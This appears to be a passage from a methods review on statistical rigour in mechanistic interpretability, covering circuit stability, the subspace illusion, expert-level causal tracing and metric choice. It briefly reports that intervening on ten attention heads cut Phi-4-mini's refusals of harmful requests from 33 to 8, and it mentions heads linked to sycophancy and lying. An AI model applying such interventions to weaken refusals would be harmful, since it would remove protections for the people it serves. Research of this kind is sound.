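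The choice of score and cut-off is also a form of selection. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reports that four heads important in ablations all ranked in the top 38 of 192 heads on a measure of copying. The probability of this happening by chance was 0.0013, but it rose to 0.0133 after correcting for the other measures and cut-offs the researchers could have used.

A shuffle also has to preserve anything other than the claimed effect that could produce the result. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 most important heads for sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B were also among the top 15 for lying. If the important heads for every behaviour cluster in the same few layers, some overlap is inevitable. The researchers therefore shuffled heads only within each layer, and the overlap remained far above chance in all eight models they tested this way.

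Finally, repeated measurements may not be independent. *Readable, Faithful, Used* ran each type of experiment on 12 pairs of personas, with 20 questions per pair. It based its significance tests on the 12 pairs instead of the 240 answers, because answers from the same pair share that pair's peculiarities. By the same reasoning, a comparison of two fine-tuned models has a sample size of one training run per model, however many prompts the researcher uses.

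### Do the rankings survive new prompts and seeds?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when researchers repeat the search. They calculated the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on each prompt. A connection's effect typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. When they approximated the effects with edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation added considerable noise.

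They then drew 100 new datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement, and searched for a circuit in each. They compared pairs of circuits with the Jaccard index:

J = (connections in both circuits) / (connections in either circuit)

The average overlap across three models and three tasks was 0.561, which is the score two circuits of 100 connections each would get if they shared about 72. Settings made a larger difference in one case. The overlap for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on one task was only 0.086 after switching from the sum over prompts to the median and patching in counterfactual values instead of averages.

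These figures partly reflect how small and poor some of the circuits were. On the two-names task in the same model, the circuits ranged in size from 3 to 12 and disagreed with the full model's answer on 69–82% of prompts. When circuits are this small, one difference lowers the index sharply: two circuits with six connections each that share five have an index of only 0.71. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets, which is a demanding standard for circuits of that size.

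Better estimates remove some of the instability. Instead of averaging the gradients equally, as integrated gradients do, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, weight each one by how much the activation changes at that step:

effect ≈ Σₖ (∂F/∂a at step k) × (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

Circuits found this way overlapped between datasets at least as much as those found with integrated gradients, and often more. But some variation exists in the model itself, and no estimator can remove it. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the prompt templates fell into two groups, and the circuits for one group had almost nothing in common with those for the other.

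Méloux and colleagues found much more overlap when they paraphrased prompts, with an average index of 0.799. However, they didn't paraphrase the verb task, and they averaged over many prompts before choosing a circuit, whereas Wu and colleagues also compared circuits for individual prompts. Averaging can hide the fact that an MLP layer routes information in one template and does nothing in another, so results for each template are more informative.

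Circuits are sometimes stable across training runs. Darade and Thorat searched for circuits in three arithmetic transformers trained from different random seeds. Of the 18 links between token positions that appeared in any circuit, 17 appeared in all three. The models were small and had a single, precisely defined task, which probably made their circuits more consistent.

Even unlimited data may not single out one circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined small networks trained on a simple logical function and found many different circuits that reproduced it perfectly, each with several valid interpretations. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. Unstable rankings are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it, because they might stabilize with more data or better estimates.

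Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons in language models. Among the chained questions where patching the full group changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Finding a group of neurons that is sufficient to change the answer therefore doesn't show that the model relies on that group alone.

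### The subspace illusion

Researchers often patch one direction within a component's activation instead of the whole activation. They can find that direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains it so that patching changes the answer as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed even in a layer that contributes nothing to the behaviour.

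Let h and h′ be an MLP layer's neuron activations on two prompts, and v a direction of length 1. Patching along v gives

h_patched = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

To have an effect, v must take different values on the two prompts and must be able to change the output. These two properties can come from unrelated directions. Let n be a direction that differs between the prompts but that the down-projection D maps to zero, and r a direction that affects the output but has the same value on both prompts. Patching along either one alone changes nothing. Patching along their combination v = (n + r)/√2 changes the layer's output by

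½ (n · h′ − n · h) D r

The difference along n therefore activates r, which is otherwise constant on these prompts. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant pathway. MLP layers have many directions where this can happen. For example, GPT-2 small's down-projection maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so it discards at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron activations.

Their smallest example has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x) and an output of 2h₂ + h₃, so the output equals x and comes only from the third unit. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0) from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, as if the patch had replaced the value of the third unit, which is still 1.

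They found the same pattern on the two-names task in GPT-2 small. They swapped the order of the first two names, then patched activations at the last position in layer 8, between the heads that write the position signal and the Name Movers that use it:

| What they patched | Fall in the logit difference | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
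| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that D discards | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Direction that most shifts the Name Movers' attention | 111.5% | 45.1% |

Patching the whole MLP activation slightly favoured the correct name, but patching one direction within it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect depended on a component of the direction that can't affect the output by itself. In the residual stream, by contrast, the learned direction agreed with the result of patching the whole stream and with a direction calculated from the heads' attention scores.

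The illusion also affects the evidence that MLP layers store facts. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction in an MLP layer is roughly equivalent to a rank-1 edit of its weights. An edit can therefore insert a new fact through a dormant pathway, even in a layer that never stored the old one. This would explain why causal tracing predicts so poorly which layers are easy to edit.

Researchers disagree about whether "illusion" is the right word. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that Wu and others (2024) dispute the dormant-pathway interpretation in a reply. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in their three-unit example, because rotating the hidden units makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal. They argue that real models are different because the same rotation would have to mix an MLP layer's neurons with the residual stream. The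 layer might instead contain two real signals that cancel, with the patch changing only one. They consider this unlikely because almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would need such a pair.

*Whose Effect Is It?* compares each learned direction with a patch of the whole state, which avoids the question of which pathway is real. If Δ is the difference between the two states and w is the gradient of the output, patching along a unit direction d has an effect of roughly (w · d)(d · Δ). For any complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w · Δ, the effect of patching the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole patch only if the other directions have a combined effect of the opposite sign. For example, with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), the whole patch has no effect, but the two diagonal directions have effects of +0.5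 and −0.5.

Training can select a direction that has a larger effect than the whole state containing it. When DAS used the standard cross-entropy loss on film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one direction of the final state moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole state. Training the direction to match the whole-state effect instead removed most of the excess across fourteen models. By this standard, even Makelov and colleagues' successful case looks somewhat inflated, with an effect of 140.7% for the direction against 123.6% for the whole state.

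This is a particular danger in tests for routing, because the excess came mostly through attention weights and appeared even where patching the whole state had no significant effect. A learned direction may therefore change where a later head attends even if the layer's actual output never does. Freezing the attention weights would then remove the effect and seem to confirm routing, but the result would apply only to the artificial vector. Sending the MLP layer's complete output, taken from a real prompt, along the same path guards against this error.

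### Effects that disappear at a finer scale

The opposite mistake is to find a real effect in a whole layer and attribute it to one of its parts. Mixture-of-experts models make this easy to test, because researchers can patch each layer's parallel MLP blocks, the experts, separately. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, added noise to the subject of a factual statement and restored clean MLP outputs at the last position. They chose a layer and an expert on 128 facts and tested both on another 128:

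| Model | Logits recovered by the whole layer | By the chosen expert | Chosen expert's advantage over other active experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 44 | +0.90 | +0.46 | +0.40 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, layer 19 | +0.46 | +0.10 | −0.18 |

In Qwen, one expert accounts for about half of the layer's effect. When the researchers compared it with an expert that had a similar router weight and scaled both changes to the same length, the first expert's advantage shrank to 0.19 but remained clear. Using the first expert's contribution from a different fact recovered nothing. In Mixtral, the layer's effect was real, but the chosen expert did worse than the other active expert.

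The effect returned when the researchers restored both experts that Mixtral's router had selected on the clean prompt. This is unsurprising, because a layer's output is the sum of its experts' contributions, so restoring enough of them must reproduce the effect. The better evidence is that this pair recovered 0.30 logits more than random pairs. But that comparison favours the selected pair, since an expert that the router never selected contributes nothing. Against other pairs of experts that were active in either the clean or the noisy run, the advantage was smaller, at 0.18 logits, but still significant.

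Researchers who want to shrink mixture-of-experts models often remove experts that the router seldom uses or that have small activations. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese tested whether such statistics predict an expert's causal importance, which they measured by intervening on experts at individual tokens in three models. None of the statistics did so after correction for multiple comparisons, and all 60 combinations of statistic and layer had small effects (Cohen's d below 0.17).

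A null result like this could mean that the test was too weak to detect an effect. Engmann and colleagues therefore also tested the router's weight for each token and found a significant relationship in the last such layer of one model (d = 0.231), so the test could detect at least a modest effect. They conclude that pruning methods work because the early layers are so redundant that almost any choice of experts is adequate.

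Neither study tests whether an MLP layer redirects attention, but the same problem arises with ordinary MLP layers. If patching a layer's output changes which tokens an attention head attends to, it doesn't follow that one neuron is responsible. We also can't predict from a neuron's average activity what removing it would do on a given prompt.

### Different measures, different rankings

The choice of F can change which layer looks most important. Suppose a model chooses between a right answer, a wrong answer and an unrelated word, with logits of 4, 0 and 0. Removing layer P raises the wrong answer's logit by 2, and removing layer Q raises the unrelated word's by 5:

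| | Logit difference | Probability of the right answer | KL divergence from the intact model | Word the model outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 4 | 0.96 | 0 | Right answer |
| Layer P removed | 2 | 0.87 | 0.07 | Right answer |
| Layer Q removed | 4 | 0.27 | 1.19 | Unrelated word |

Only layer P matters when the effect is measured by logit difference, but layer Q matters far more than layer P by every other measure. Logit difference suits a question about how the model chooses between two names, while KL divergence also reflects changes unrelated to the task.

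Probability and generated text can miss effects that the logit difference detects. When Lu and colleagues restored the chosen Qwen expert, the right answer became more probable in 67% of cases but never became the model's top prediction. Makelov and colleagues defend the logit difference because several components often contribute to one answer. A component that supplies half of the change may not alter any answers by itself, but a few such components together would.

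The logit difference is useful for finding mechanisms, but it is a poor predictor of what a model will write. After Phi-4-mini's gate head was removed, the model still refused 32 of 33 harmful requests, compared with all 33 before, although intervening on ten heads across several layers reduced refusals to 8. Adding the difference between two models' activations changed multiple-choice scores substantially but hardly changed the written answers. A claim about behaviour therefore needs evidence from generated text, preferably rated by people who don't know which intervention produced it.

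Ratios can mislead when the denominator is small. If a model's logit difference between two prompts is 0.02 and a circuit's is 0.10, the circuit's faithfulness is 5, which looks like a catastrophic failure even though the two values differ by only 0.08. Wu and colleagues found that the worst faithfulness scores on individual prompts often arose this way. Reporting the raw values alongside the ratio makes such cases easy to recognise.

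### The least evidence for each claim

These are minimum requirements, each measured on prompts that played no part in choosing the layer or the later components:

| Claim about an MLP layer | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It matters | Replacing its output with one from a real, matched prompt changes the behaviour more than matched random changes do. A constant replacement checks for signals that don't vary between prompts. |
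| It acts through named components | Changing its output only where those components read it changes the behaviour. Holding those components at their original outputs removes much of the layer's total effect, while holding matched others does not. |
| It routes | Its complete natural output changes a later head's attention through the query or key. That change in attention alters the behaviour with the values held fixed, and freezing the attention removes the effect. |
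| Its role differs after fine-tuning | The same test gives different results in the base and fine-tuned models on the same prompts and answer tokens. The difference exceeds the variation between resampled prompts and between training seeds. |
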